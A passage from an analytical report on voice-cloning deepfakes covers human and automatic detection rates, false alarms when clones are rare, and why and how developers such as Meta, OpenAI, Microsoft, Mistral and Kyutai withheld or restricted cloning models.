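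Attention matters less than one might expect. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders, and the task did not generally make them worse at telling the two apart. But this result may not apply to someone being told that their daughter has been kidnapped, which is very different from doing a memory task.

### What 60% accuracy is worth

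When half the clips are fake, guessing is right 50% of the time, so a listener who recognises 60% of clones does ten points better than chance. But listeners also mistake real voices for clones. Participants in Barrington and colleagues' study called 32.6% of real voices fake. At these rates, a verdict of "fake" would be right about 65% of the time in a test with equal numbers of real and cloned voices.

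Outside the laboratory, nearly all calls are genuine, so false accusations would far outnumber the clones caught. Suppose one call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and someone with those average scores judges 100,000 calls. They would catch about 61 of the 100 clones but wrongly accuse about 32,600 real callers, or more than 500 for each clone caught.

### What detectors learn

Automatic detectors don't necessarily share these weaknesses. A detector is usually a neural network trained on recordings labelled real or fake. It gives each new recording a score and flags it as fake if the score is above a set threshold. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that it flags, and specificity is the share of real recordings that it doesn't. Researchers often report the equal error rate instead, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly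 flagged. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real recording. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

A neural network trained to detect clones learns whatever separates the real recordings from the cloned ones in its training data. That may be a flaw in how one type of generator builds sound waves, or something irrelevant, such as the length of the silences. A detector that relies on either can work very well until the clones come from different generators.

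Many detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, a public collection whose fakes come from systems built in 2018 or earlier. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports that six detectors all scored above 0.978 AUROC on a sample of it, so it is no longer much use for comparing them. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) recounts that on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that had actually circulated, audio detectors' scores were about half what they had been on earlier benchmarks, which would reduce a detector that had scored near 1 to guessing.

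### New generators

Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight published detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems, including VoxCPM 1.5, a predecessor of the VoxCPM2 described earlier. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29%, and four had rates of 47% or more, about the same as guessing. One reached 58%, which means it tended to score fake speech as more genuine than real speech. Every detector had a rate of at least 41% on Seed-VC, a system that converts one person's speech into another's voice.

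Sharma and Wang also added noise or compression to the fakes. Oddly, white noise lowered the best detector's error rate from 26.7% to as little as 17.4%, while MP3 compression raised it to 48.4%. But they processed only the fakes, not the real clips, so a detector could do well just by detecting the noise. The 26.7% error rate on unprocessed fakes is more reliable, though still poor.

Commercial detectors do far better. The company Podonos runs a public ranking based on 4,524 English clips, half of them real and half generated by about 25 current cloning and text-to-speech systems, and keeps the correct answers private. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) describes the ranking's 29 October 2026 release, which covers 28 detectors. Two versions of Neural Defend's ARCAS tied for first place with 99.93% accuracy, or three errors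 each. Thirteen detectors scored above 95%, up from two in May, but nine of the 11 detectors with downloadable weights scored between 48% and 63%.

The ranking may omit bad results, because vendors now run their own detectors on the clips, send in the answers and see their scores before deciding whether to publish them. The real recordings, which make up half of the test, come from three well-known public collections of people reading aloud. A detector could learn to recognise those collections, and this would not be visible in the ranking. These are better reasons for caution than Selvarajan and colleagues' jobs at Neural Defend, since Podonos did the scoring.

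Even so, the best software can detect modern clones in clean English speech. The failures come from older, freely available software, which a small company or a journalist without a budget is most likely to use.

The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game falls between these extremes. It was right 94.5% of the time overall, but only 83.7% on speech from systems that generate audio with a language model, as many current cloning models do. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells detection software.

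### Other languages and phone lines

There is much less evidence for other languages. Podonos tests only English, and Sharma and Wang do not give separate results for Spanish. Hong and colleagues tested voice logins with Mandarin clones. They report that detection gets worse with generators absent from the training data and with attacks in another language. They doubt that adding more examples will be enough, because attackers can always choose a newer generator or combine several.

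Phone lines compress speech with codecs, which encode sound in less data and can erase the traces a detector relies on. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) measured this effect in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, using a simple detector based on 36 properties of the sound. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the codecs differed from those in training. The rate for a version that used only four properties, all related to the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, mainly because it started out worse.

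Heavy compression can make detectors less accurate. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a test in which one detector's error score on a collection called "Wild" rose from 8.28 to 25.13 at the lowest bitrate, but hardly changed at moderate ones. Some newer codecs use neural networks to rebuild the sound, and with one of these the score rose to 43.31. To address this, detectors can be trained on speech that has passed through such codecs, but they can then learn to treat compression itself as a sign of fakery and flag genuine callers.

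### False alarms when clones are rare

A detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity sounds dependable. Suppose a phone company uses it to screen 100,000 calls, of which 100, or one in 1,000, use a cloned voice:

- Of the 100 cloned calls, it catches 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 99,900 real calls, it wrongly flags 5%, or 4,995.

Dividing 4,995 by 95 gives about 53 false alarms for each true one. Fewer than 2% of the people whose calls set off the alarm would be using a clone. In general, if p is the share of calls that are cloned, the number of false alarms per clone caught is:

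(1 − p)(1 − specificity) / (p × sensitivity)

The same sum for some of the listeners and detectors above, again with one cloned call in 1,000, gives:

| Listener or detector | Real speech flagged | Fakes missed | False alarms per clone caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% | about 1 |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.7% | 0.4% | 7 |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% | 34 |
| *Worked example* | *5%* | *5%* | *53* |
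| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% | 64 |
| Best detector in Sharma and Wang's test | 29.0% | 29.0% | 408 |
| Barrington and colleagues' listeners | 32.6% | 39.2% | 536 |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% | 556 |

The commercial detectors' error rates come from Podonos's clean recordings, so the rates for real phone calls could be much higher. Reality Defender's rates cover only the 83% of clips that it accepted. Hive looks better than Pindrop here only because the last column counts just false alarms and leaves out missed fakes. Hive misses nearly a third of the fakes.

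ARCAS's result is impressive, but two or three false alarms among 2,262 real clips are too few to estimate such a low rate precisely. ARCAS's usefulness also depends on how common clones are, which nobody knows. If one call in 100,000 were cloned, ARCAS would raise about 100 false alarms for each clone it caught.

Detectors are more useful when something else has already raised suspicion. Suppose a bank checks only calls that request an unusual transfer, and one in ten of those is cloned. The detector from the worked example would then correctly flag about two cloned calls for every false alarm. The consequences of a mistake also matter. A bank can tolerate many false alarms if each one leads only to a callback, but not if each one freezes a customer's account.

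### Relying on detection after release

A developer who releases a model and expects others to catch its misuse therefore relies on a detector that recognizes that model's output, works over a phone line, and raises few enough false alarms that people keep it switched on. None of the published results here establishes that a detector can do all three. Listeners are a weaker safeguard than detectors, but they are often the only one, because people who answer a distress call seldom have a detector running.

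Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to detecting clones with software. Neural Defend reports that ARCAS needs about a tenth of a second per clip. But checking calls means letting software monitor private conversations, which Barrington and colleagues regard as a serious privacy problem. A watermark would make clones easier for software to detect, but only those from developers who add one.

Detectors also do worst on generators they were not trained on, so a new model's clones are harder to detect at first. A developer could reduce this problem by giving detector companies samples before release and testing their detectors on its own clones that have been passed through telephone codecs. Podonos has made telephone versions of its 4,524 clips, using nine combinations of codec and bitrate, but has not yet published results for them.

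## Deciding whether to withhold a model

A developer who can't rely on listeners or software to detect cloned voices can still withhold the model. Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft each withheld a voice-cloning model between June 2023 and June 2024. The press attributed all three decisions to fear of misuse, but only Meta and OpenAI gave that reason.

### Voicebox

Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) announced a model that could match the sound of a voice from a two-second sample. Meta trained it on more than 50,000 hours of public-domain audiobooks in six languages, teaching it to fill gaps in recordings using the transcript and the surrounding sound. This training also let it replace a misspoken word, remove a dog's bark from a recording, or generate French speech in an English speaker's voice. Meta compared it with VALL-E, an earlier Microsoft model that Meta considered the best English system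 of the time. Voicebox had a word error rate of 1.9%, against 5.9% for VALL-E, and a similarity score of 0.681, against 0.580. It also ran up to 20 times faster.

Meta withheld the Voicebox model and code, citing "the potential risks of misuse". It didn't specify which misuse it feared or what would change its mind. It published audio samples and a research paper describing the method and a classifier for distinguishing Voicebox's output from real speech. Because outsiders couldn't run Voicebox, the classifier would have been useful mainly if the model had leaked.

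Meta withheld Voicebox but published a paper explaining the idea behind it, and the paper had more effect than the classifier. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* places Voicebox in the same line of research as F5-TTS, a cloning model that anyone can now download. The most Meta could gain by withholding its model was the time other teams needed to build something similar.

### Voice Engine

Voice Engine was more than a year old when OpenAI told the public that it could clone voices. The company had been showing the model to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, had sold preset voices made with it, and had begun private tests of custom voices with a few partners. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published on 29 March 2024, about two months after the Biden robocall, OpenAI explained that it would preview the technology but not release it widely, because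 of the potential for misuse. It added that the risks were especially prominent in an election year.

OpenAI was more specific than Meta about what should be in place before release. It wrote that any broad deployment should include a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a no-go list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also wanted changes it couldn't make itself: better public education, policies to protect people's voices, ways of tracing where audio comes from, and an end to voice login for bank accounts and other sensitive information.

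The request about voice login was the most concrete of these, and some evidence already supported it. Biometric Update's *Meta declines to make voice tool public* describes how an Australian journalist used a clone of their own voice to get into a Centrelink account, which holds a person's welfare records. A British security researcher got into a bank account the same way. Both were tests, not thefts, but they showed that voice login could fail outside a laboratory.

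In June 2024 OpenAI repeated its requests and announced that GPT-4o, a new model that could produce speech directly, would also be limited to preset voices. By December 2025 it allowed some customers to clone voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to OpenAI's Custom Voices, a service for companies that want their own voice for customer support or a brand character. To ensure safe use, OpenAI limited the service to "eligible customers", who had to go through an account director or the sales team.

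The limit was still in OpenAI's guide in October 2026. An approved organisation can create up to 20 voices from recordings. Neither the announcement nor the guide explains who is eligible. They also don't mention bank login, so the banks' progress doesn't seem to have been a condition for opening the service. They don't mention Voice Engine either, and the service may well run on a newer model.

### VALL-E 2

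In June 2024, Microsoft's researchers described VALL-E 2 as the first cloning model to reach "human parity". The claim covers only two collections of English speech, LibriSpeech and VCTK. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* reports that the model's speech scored better than real recordings on word error rate, listeners' comparisons of naturalness, and listeners' ratings of likeness to the speaker. A clone can score better than a real recording on such measures if the real speaker mumbled or had a poor microphone.

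The headline of Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* said that the scientists thought the model, VALL-E 2, was too dangerous to release. Microsoft's wording is milder, calling VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and stating that it has no plans to put the model in a product or widen public access. Microsoft separately lists misuse risks, namely fooling voice identification and impersonating a specific speaker, but doesn't give them as the reason. The headline rules out a release, but the paper itself, *VALL-E 2* (2024), sets conditions for one. It states that a version for use with real-world speakers should include a way for the speaker to approve the use of their voice and a model to detect the synthetic speech.

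The sentence about having no plans also looks like standard text. Microsoft uses it almost word for word for VALL-E R, a related model promoted mainly for its robustness and speed. Corporate research groups build many things that never become products, and saying there are no plans to turn a model into one isn't a safety decision.

VALL-E 2's page still carried the same sentence in July 2026, but Microsoft did not regard voice cloning in general as too dangerous to sell and had gone ahead with it elsewhere. Ascott (2024), in *Microsoft Unveils Voice Cloning Feature, Raising Urgent Security Questions*, reported that from early 2025 the Teams meeting software would interpret users' speech into as many as nine languages in a simulation of their own voice. Microsoft's cloud service also offers a "personal voice". Neowin's *Microsoft's new AI voice model could be a deepfake game changer* describes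 a test version open to users and full access for businesses that apply, under terms that require the speaker's explicit consent.

### The argument for waiting

None of the three companies set out a full argument for withholding a model, but their statements and the evidence so far can be combined into one with four steps.

Voice-cloning models are easy to misuse. In January 2023, five months before the Voicebox announcement, ElevenLabs opened a test version of its service that could clone anyone's voice from a few minutes of audio. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) reports that social media users quickly began sharing a fake Hillary Clinton voice. Cloning has since become easier. text/plain's *Attack Technique* (2026) describes a clone made with a web app, which its author thought would be plausible to people who knew the author's voice. The clone had some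 flaws, such as reading "can't" as "can tee" when the text contained curly apostrophes. An attacker could avoid that by preparing the text carefully, and could hide other flaws with background noise or the sound of a bad phone line.

Detection is poor where it matters most, because the person who answers a distress call is usually relying on their ears alone.

Released weights can't be recalled. According to Microsoft (2025), it published VibeVoice, a model for generating long conversations such as podcasts, on 25 August 2025. It removed the text-to-speech code on 5 September, after finding people using it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Nearly a year later, a copy of the larger version was still online under the name *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*. By contrast, a company that runs its model as a hosted service can cut off a customer or switch off a feature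 for everyone in an afternoon.

Delaying release also gives people and institutions time to adapt. Banks can replace voice login, families can agree on code words and legislators can write rules. When the harm is uncertain, there is some value in waiting to learn more, because a developer can still release the model later but can't take it back once it is out.

Most of the argument depends on that last step, because the first three apply equally to the cloning models that are already public. They show that a bad release would be hard to undo, but not that one more release would make things much worse. The evidence that institutions use the time well is mixed. OpenAI spent months privately showing policymakers what cloning could do, but the FCC ruled on AI voices less than three weeks after the Biden robocall. Visible misuse may do more than a private warning to make institutions act.

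Withholding a model can also slow the improvement of detectors, because if nobody outside the company can use the model, it produces no clones to train detectors on. Meta's description of its classifier may have helped a little, but a few audio samples on a website can't replace thousands of clips.

### What refusal costs

One argument against withholding a model is that similar models can already be downloaded. The VoxCPM2 team compared 23 open models, three of them its own, with six closed ones on a standard English and Chinese cloning test. An open model, LongCat-Audio-DiT, had the highest similarity scores in both languages, with 78.6% in English, against 77.1% for the best closed model, and 81.8% in Chinese, against 79.7%. The comparison didn't include Voicebox, Voice Engine or VALL-E 2, so it doesn't show that open models have overtaken those three. Open models could still be useful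 to criminals, who only need a clone that is convincing over the phone.

Not every criminal can install one of these models, so a hosted service's refusal probably still stops some careless or hurried people, and it might have stopped the Biden robocall.

Withholding a model also harms people who have good uses for a clone, and some of the best examples come from the companies that withheld their models. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They needed only a 15-second sample, taken from a video she had recorded for a school project. Livox, which makes communication apps for people with disabilities, used the model to offer non-verbal users non-robotic voices that stay the same across languages. Dimagi used it to give community health workers spoken feedback in Swahili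 and in Sheng, an informal mixed language of Kenya.

The short sample matters a great deal to people who can no longer read a script aloud and have only old videos and voicemails. Microsoft's *Custom neural voice* describes a more traditional process, in which the customer chooses a script and sets up a "voice talent" to record it. That could work for someone who has just been diagnosed with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away speech, but not for someone who has already lost the ability to read aloud. Microsoft suggests that VALL-E 2's methods could help people with ALS or aphasia (a loss of language, often after a stroke), but says in the same place that it has no plans to release the model.

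Engadget's *Microsoft's neural voice tool for people with speech disabilities* describes Microsoft's plan to launch "Speak For Me" later in 2024. This accessibility feature would let people with ALS and other speech disabilities communicate in a custom voice. Microsoft also showed some concern about misuse, saying it was "committed to making sure this technology is used for good". The company reportedly shelved the feature, but the article doesn't establish that it did, or that the risks were the reason. Better evidence is needed before counting the feature as a benefit lost to caution.

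Translators and their audiences also lose out when a model is withheld. HeyGen, another of OpenAI's partners, used Voice Engine to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice and accent. Scammers used tools from HeyGen and one other company to make the false endorsements described earlier. It is unknown whether Voice Engine made any of those voices, but a developer who relies on trusted partners also relies on whatever controls those partners place on their own customers.

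OpenAI's partnerships show that a developer can deliver some of the benefits without a general release, but people it doesn't choose miss out. One patient got her voice back through an American hospital group, but patients elsewhere with the same tumour had no way to apply.

When a developer withholds a model, researchers cannot test its weaknesses or adapt it to a language the developer neglected. Alania-2 itself depended on a released model, VoxCPM2. PatientDesk could not find nearly enough clean Turkish speech, so it generated 90% of its training speech with VoxCPM2, whose developers had released it with fine-tuning code under a licence that permits commercial use.

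### When caution is also good business

Withholding a model keeps it from competitors as well as criminals. The company can still charge for access, monitor how customers use the product and choose the most profitable ones. OpenAI requires "eligible customers" to speak to its sales team. These could be customers who have passed a safety review or customers with large enough budgets, but OpenAI hasn't published its criteria. Refusing to release a model can also bring good publicity, since few papers on speech synthesis would have made the general press without the suggestion of danger.

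The stated reasons may still be true. Companies can have two motives at once, and OpenAI's restrictions presumably cost it some sales. Outsiders can check whether a developer has named the misuse it fears, stated what would have to change before a release, and given samples to people who build detectors. A cautious developer would do these things, while a merely commercial one would have little reason to. Holding back things that nobody could use to impersonate anyone would suggest a commercial motive. OpenAI does better than Meta at naming the misuse and stating conditions for release, though its conditions were too loose for anyone to tell when it had met them.

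### Added risk

Both sides of this argument tend to count the wrong harm. Supporters of withholding point to everything criminals do with cloned voices, and opponents point out that criminals can do it anyway. What matters for the decision is the difference that the release makes:

added risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

Here E is the expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The second term is the baseline, which is almost never zero.

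Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals in some country would make 10,000 scam calls with cloned voices next year using existing tools. If one call in a hundred succeeds and costs the victim $5,000, the baseline harm is $500,000. A new model that is easier to use brings in another 500 calls, and its slightly better clones raise the success rate to 1.1%. The expected harm is then 10,500 × 0.011 × $5,000, or $577,500, so the model adds $77,500. A critic who blamed the developer for the full $577,500 would overstate the model's effect more than sevenfold, but the developer would also be wrong to call the effect zero because the tools already exist.

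The same calculation can be used to estimate the value of delay. If another company will release an equally good model in six months regardless, the first developer's release adds only about half of the $77,500, because the calls after that would have happened anyway. Withholding a model therefore makes the most difference when its developer is well ahead of everyone else, and less as others catch up.

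On this measure, Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox was easier to defend in June 2023 than it would be now. The main public alternative called for a few minutes of audio, while Voicebox needed two seconds, so a release would have exposed people to cloning even if they had hardly any recordings online. Today anyone can download Voxtral TTS, which needs three seconds, so releasing Voicebox now would probably add very little risk.

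The baseline for judging a release is the harm expected without it. This baseline includes the effects of every earlier release, so ten developers can each correctly find that their own model adds only a little harm, even if the ten models together add a lot. The baseline also depends on how other developers react to a decision to withhold. If a well-known company's refusal to release persuades others to wait, the harm without the release is lower than a count of existing models suggests, and the added risk of releasing is higher. Nobody has measured this effect for voice cloning, but the steady supply of open models since 2023 suggests that it was weak.

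The benefits of a release, like its risks, should be counted only if they go beyond what public models already offer, which people who favour release sometimes forget. If good cloning models are already available, a new release adds little risk but also helps few patients, because their doctors could use one of the others. Both the benefits and the risks are greater when a model does something the public ones can't, such as speaking a neglected language.

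### Alania-2 as a test

Alania-2 is a convenient case because its developers compared it with VoxCPM2, the public model that generated most of its training speech. They also trained VoxCPM2 further on their own Turkish data, which shows roughly what a competent team could achieve with the public model.

| | VoxCPM2 | VoxCPM2 with further Turkish training | Alania-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | public | not released | not released |
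| Parameters (the numbers set in training) | 2.3 billion | 2.3 billion | 0.49 billion |
| Character errors, female / male built-in voice | 2.7% / 2.9% | 2.4% / 2.3% | 2.7% / 2.8% |
| Character errors when given a style instruction | 2.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Predicted naturalness, out of 5 | 3.77 | 3.73 | 3.57 |
| Similarity of a Turkish clone made from an English recording | *not given* | 0.64 | 0.41 |
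| Requests per second on one H200 processor | *not given* | 8 | 12 |

Alania-2 is mostly the worse choice for impersonating someone. It is about as intelligible as the public model and sounds slightly less natural. It was also much worse than the retrained VoxCPM2 at cloning a voice from an English recording, although Saygili and colleagues measured this before the last stage of Alania-2's training. A scammer targeting a Turkish family would more likely have a Turkish recording, and the gap might be smaller with one.

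Alania-2's advantage is that it costs less to run, because it handles 50% more requests on the same hardware. That would matter to someone making thousands of calls. But someone with only the weights wouldn't have everything the service can do. Alania-2 can't read digits, so a scammer without PatientDesk's text rules would have to write out every amount in words. The speed also depends partly on PatientDesk's serving code, and neither the rules nor the code is public.

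Withholding the weights also wouldn't delay a determined team for long. Training took about 210 hours of H200 time, or less than nine days on a single processor. At the speed PatientDesk reports, generating the 16,423 hours of synthetic speech it kept would take about another eight days on one H100, though the actual generation took longer because PatientDesk discarded clips that failed its checks. PatientDesk has also published 3,411 hours of synthetic Turkish speech. A team would still have to repeat the filtering and the failed experiments, but a team intent on fraud would have little reason to do so because VoxCPM2 is already available.

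The baseline also includes PatientDesk's own service, where anyone who signs up can already make an instant clone by stating that the speaker has agreed. Publishing the weights would remove that statement, the company's record of it and its ability to close an account. Those controls matter, but a user who wants to avoid them can already use VoxCPM2. The added risk of releasing Alania-2 therefore looks small, and so does the added benefit, apart from cheaper Turkish speech for people who can't afford much hardware.

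Saygili and colleagues don't say why they withhold the weights. They mention withholding them three times: beside a list of the datasets they do release, in their ethics section just before a paragraph on fraud and harassment, and in a closing note on which data and code are public. They never cite safety as the reason, though a reader could easily infer it from the ethics section. They disclose that they work for PatientDesk, which sells access to the model.

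The company's other release decisions are more informative. It has published Antalia-2 Mini, a small single-voice model that can't clone voices, which fits a safety motive. But it hasn't published Duyu, its Turkish speech recogniser, which turns speech into text and can't impersonate anyone. The wish to protect products it sells explains why the company keeps both Alania-2 and Duyu private, while fear of misuse would explain only Alania-2.

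A company doesn't need a safety reason to keep its product private. But other developers deciding whether to release a model shouldn't cite Alania-2 as a precedent for withholding one because of misuse. PatientDesk could reduce more harm by tightening the checks on its instant voice clones, which still rely on the user's word, than by keeping the model's weights private.

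## Choosing what to release: hosted access, partial weights or the whole model

PatientDesk keeps Alania-2 on its own servers and sells access to it. Other developers have removed a model's ability to clone before letting anyone download it, or have released the complete model to people who accept certain terms. Kyutai, a non-profit AI lab in Paris, did the first with Kyutai TTS in 2025 and the second with Pocket TTS in 2026. The choice determines which safeguards still work once somebody has access.

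| Form of release | Example | Controls that remain after access | Who the developer can cut off | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, preset voices only | OpenAI's 2023 text-to-speech service | All | Any customer | Every voice except the presets |
| Hosted cloning for approved customers | OpenAI's Custom Voices | All, including consent checks | Any customer | Cloning, for those who don't qualify |
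| Hosted cloning for anyone | ElevenLabs | All, including consent checks | Any account, though its owner may open another | Privacy, offline use, the chance to study the model |
| Open weights without the part that reads a new voice | Kyutai TTS, Voxtral TTS | The missing part, until someone replaces it | Nobody | The use of their own voice |
| Gated download | Pocket TTS | Terms of use and a record of who accepted them | People who haven't downloaded it yet | Anonymity |
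| Unrestricted open weights | VoxCPM2 | Terms of use | Nobody | Nothing |

In the three hosted forms, the model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can later add a consent check or text filter that applies to every customer at once. Preset voices prevent customers from impersonating a particular person, but a scammer can use any of them to pose as a bank clerk the victim doesn't know.

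Price does little to keep criminals out of a hosted service. *Speaking of Voxtral* (Mistral AI, 2026) advertises speech at $0.016 per 1,000 characters, so a 500-character script for a fake distress call would cost less than a cent. An application process is a bigger obstacle, because the provider can look into customers before they clone anyone. However, honest users must also send their recordings and texts to the provider, and someone who has lost their speech and talks through a hosted clone depends on the provider staying in business.

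### Why removing one part disables cloning

A developer can restrict a downloadable model to preset voices by leaving out the encoder, the part that turns a reference recording into numbers the model can use. *Voxtral TTS* shows why this works in its description of its encoder.

Ten seconds of audio at 24,000 samples a second is 240,000 numbers. The encoder cuts them into slices of a hundredth of a second and merges the slices into 125 frames, each described by 292 numbers. It replaces 256 of those numbers with the index of the closest match in a list of 8,192 entries learned in training, and rounds each of the other 36 to one of 21 levels. That leaves 37 whole numbers per frame, or 4,625 for the whole recording. The language model looks up each of a frame's 37 numbers in a separate learned table and adds the resulting entries to get a single input for the frame.

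These codes are arbitrary because another training run could have matched different sounds to level 14 in the ninth position. The language model works only with its own codes, so it can't use a recording until the matching encoder has converted it.

A separate decoder turns codes back into sound, so a developer can encode a few recordings in advance, publish the results as preset voices and withhold the encoder without affecting the rest of the model. Voxtral's encoder and decoder together have about 300 million of the model's roughly 4 billion parameters. The two mirror each other, so the encoder has about half of those 300 million, and Mistral disabled cloning by leaving out roughly 4% of the model.

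People can't clone a new voice with the files Mistral published for Voxtral. The files lack the encoder, according to vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide from a project that makes software for running models, and anyone who supplies their own recording gets an error message. Mistral instead offers 20 preset voices with the download, according to Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, and stores them in a small folder beside the 8 GB file of weights. The restriction is easy to miss because the model's paper reports both that the model can clone a voice from three seconds of audio and that Mistral has released the weights.

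In Kyutai TTS, a separate network computes a voice embedding from a ten-second recording, and the main model uses that embedding to generate speech. The generated speech matches the speaker's intonation and mannerisms, and even the quality of the recording, so the embedding probably holds more detail than one meant only for comparing voices. Kyutai published the main model but not the network that computes embeddings.

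Loading a stored voice is much faster than processing a recording, so developers have a practical reason to prepare voices in advance anyway. Microsoft cited both speed and deepfake risk as reasons for supplying stored voices with one of its models. Once the stored voices exist, developers can leave out the encoder with little extra work.

### Four models with a part missing

At least four models from 2025 and 2026 came with preset voices but without the means to add new ones: Kyutai TTS, Voxtral TTS, ByteDance's MegaTTS 3 and Microsoft's VibeVoice-Realtime. Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime three months after withdrawing the code for its earlier VibeVoice model.

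| Model | Part withheld | Reason the developer gave | How to get a new voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaTTS 3 (2025) | Encoder | "Security issues" | Submit a recording for review |
| Kyutai TTS (July 2025) | Voice embedding network | To keep cloning consensual | Donate a voice for public use |
| VibeVoice-Realtime (December 2025) | Acoustic tokenizer, which encodes recordings | Deepfake risk, and speed | Ask Microsoft |
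| Voxtral TTS (March 2026) | Encoder | None | Use Mistral's hosted service |

Kyutai withheld the embedding network so that people's voices would be "only cloned consensually". It explains on its download page that it preferred this restriction to a watermark. In place of cloning, it offered hundreds of voices from research collections such as Expresso and VCTK and invited the public to donate more.

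Under Kyutai's (2025) donation terms, an adult can record a short voice sample, which Kyutai may release for anyone to copy and use, even commercially. In its privacy policy, Kyutai warns donors that others may make their voice say things they never said, and that it has "very limited means to enforce" its rules against misuse. Kyutai will delete a donated voice on request, but it can't guarantee that people who already have a copy will stop using it.

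Voice donations gave users more voices, but they were a poor substitute for private cloning. A patient losing their speech who wanted to use Kyutai TTS in their own voice would apparently have had to let everyone else use that voice too.

ByteDance published the cloning model described in *MegaTTS 3* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) without its encoder, and its staff review voices one at a time. Researchers can submit clips of up to 24 seconds to a queue. If the staff find no safety problem, they run the encoder themselves and post the resulting file, which works with the downloaded model. ByteDance therefore decides which voices can be used, even though the model runs on other people's machines. Because each review takes staff time, the arrangement can handle only small numbers of voices. ByteDance intends it for academic use and doesn't explain how the staff judge whether a voice is safe.

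In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a public request to ByteDance, the user twpc objected to the missing encoder. twpc argued that outsiders could find and fix vulnerabilities if they had all the parts, and that withholding one limits their ability to study the model and contribute to it. The complaint about research is fair, since nobody can test how well a model clones unfamiliar speakers without giving it samples of their voices. The argument about vulnerabilities is weaker, because volunteers can find and repair software bugs, but a cloning model that imitates someone without their consent is working as designed.

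Microsoft turned to partial release after people misused VibeVoice, which it had published in full. Microsoft's *VibeVoice-TTS* now has a notice, "Disabled due to widespread misuse", in place of instructions for running the model, and it no longer links to the larger version. Microsoft first wrote that the project would stay disabled until the company was confident that misuse was "no longer possible", a condition that no downloadable cloning model could meet. Microsoft left the smaller version's weights on their own page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, where they were still available a year after release.

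Microsoft removed the acoustic tokenizer from VibeVoice-Realtime so that users couldn't create their own voices. The *VibeVoice* paper lists two further safeguards, a watermark and a spoken notice in every file saying that the audio is AI-generated. These would also apply to misuse of the preset voices, which removing the tokenizer does not prevent.

### Mistral's reasons

In its announcement, research paper and download page, Mistral gives no safety reason for withholding the encoder. In the announcement, it mentions only that "a model with several reference voices" is available as open weights. On the download page, it directs people who want another voice to its hosted service, where they can record their own. Its advice on responsible use is a single sentence telling users to obey the law and avoid misuse.

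Mistral explains only one of its restrictions, the licence's ban on commercial use. It says the ban comes from the recordings behind the preset voices, which carry the same licence. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*, an article in the language-industry press, notes that earlier Voxtral models allowed commercial use and reports that developers on Reddit were soon discussing the lack of full voice customization.

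A company that wants its own brand voice now has to pay Mistral for it, so a commercial motive explains the decision to withhold cloning at least as well as a safety motive does. Mistral may have worried about misuse without mentioning it, but the other three developers stated their safety reasons, and Mistral could easily have done the same. Voxtral TTS therefore shows how a developer can withhold cloning, but it is poor evidence that Mistral considered cloning too dangerous to release.

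### Kyutai's change of course

On 13 January 2026, six months after releasing Kyutai TTS, Kyutai released Pocket TTS with voice cloning included. It has 100 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as Voxtral TTS, and needs no graphics card. On a MacBook Air, it generates speech about six times faster than real time. *Meet Pocket TTS* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the model needs five seconds of someone's voice to clone it. Kyutai later extended the model from English to five more languages.

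Kyutai requires people to share their contact information and accept its conditions before they can download *Pocket TTS*. The conditions forbid cloning a voice without "explicit and lawful consent", making fraudulent calls, and presenting generated speech as a genuine recording. Kyutai disclaims all liability for anyone who breaks them. It also offers a version without voice cloning, which people can download without sharing their contact information or accepting these conditions.

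The gate has no effect on someone who already has the files. The program accepts any audio file as a reference recording, and Kyutai's instructions don't describe any check on who is speaking. The contact details might help an investigator who already had a suspect, but would hardly identify one from a long list of downloaders. Kyutai also doesn't seem to police the consent condition closely. In a second document, also called *Pocket TTS*, it lists projects that use the program, including an add-on for the video game *Hogwarts Legacy* that lets players talk to the characters in their original voices. Kyutai doesn't say there whether the actors agreed.

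Still, offering two versions gives people who don't need cloning a reason to choose the one without it. In April 2026, Kyutai's *Text-To-Speech*, a page listing its models, showed about 35,800 downloads for the version without cloning and 32,600 for the gated one. The figures don't show why people chose each version, and some may only have wanted to avoid the form. But they suggest that a model can be useful to many people without cloning. Kyutai TTS, which has no gate and no cloning, had about 151,000 downloads in one month.

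Kyutai doesn't explain the change, either in its instructions for Pocket TTS or in *Text-to-speech*, its page presenting the two models side by side. There it still asks for voice donations to Kyutai TTS, even though it notes that Pocket TTS can clone the voice in any sample. Perhaps the lab decided that other public models had made its caution pointless.

### Models released with cloning intact

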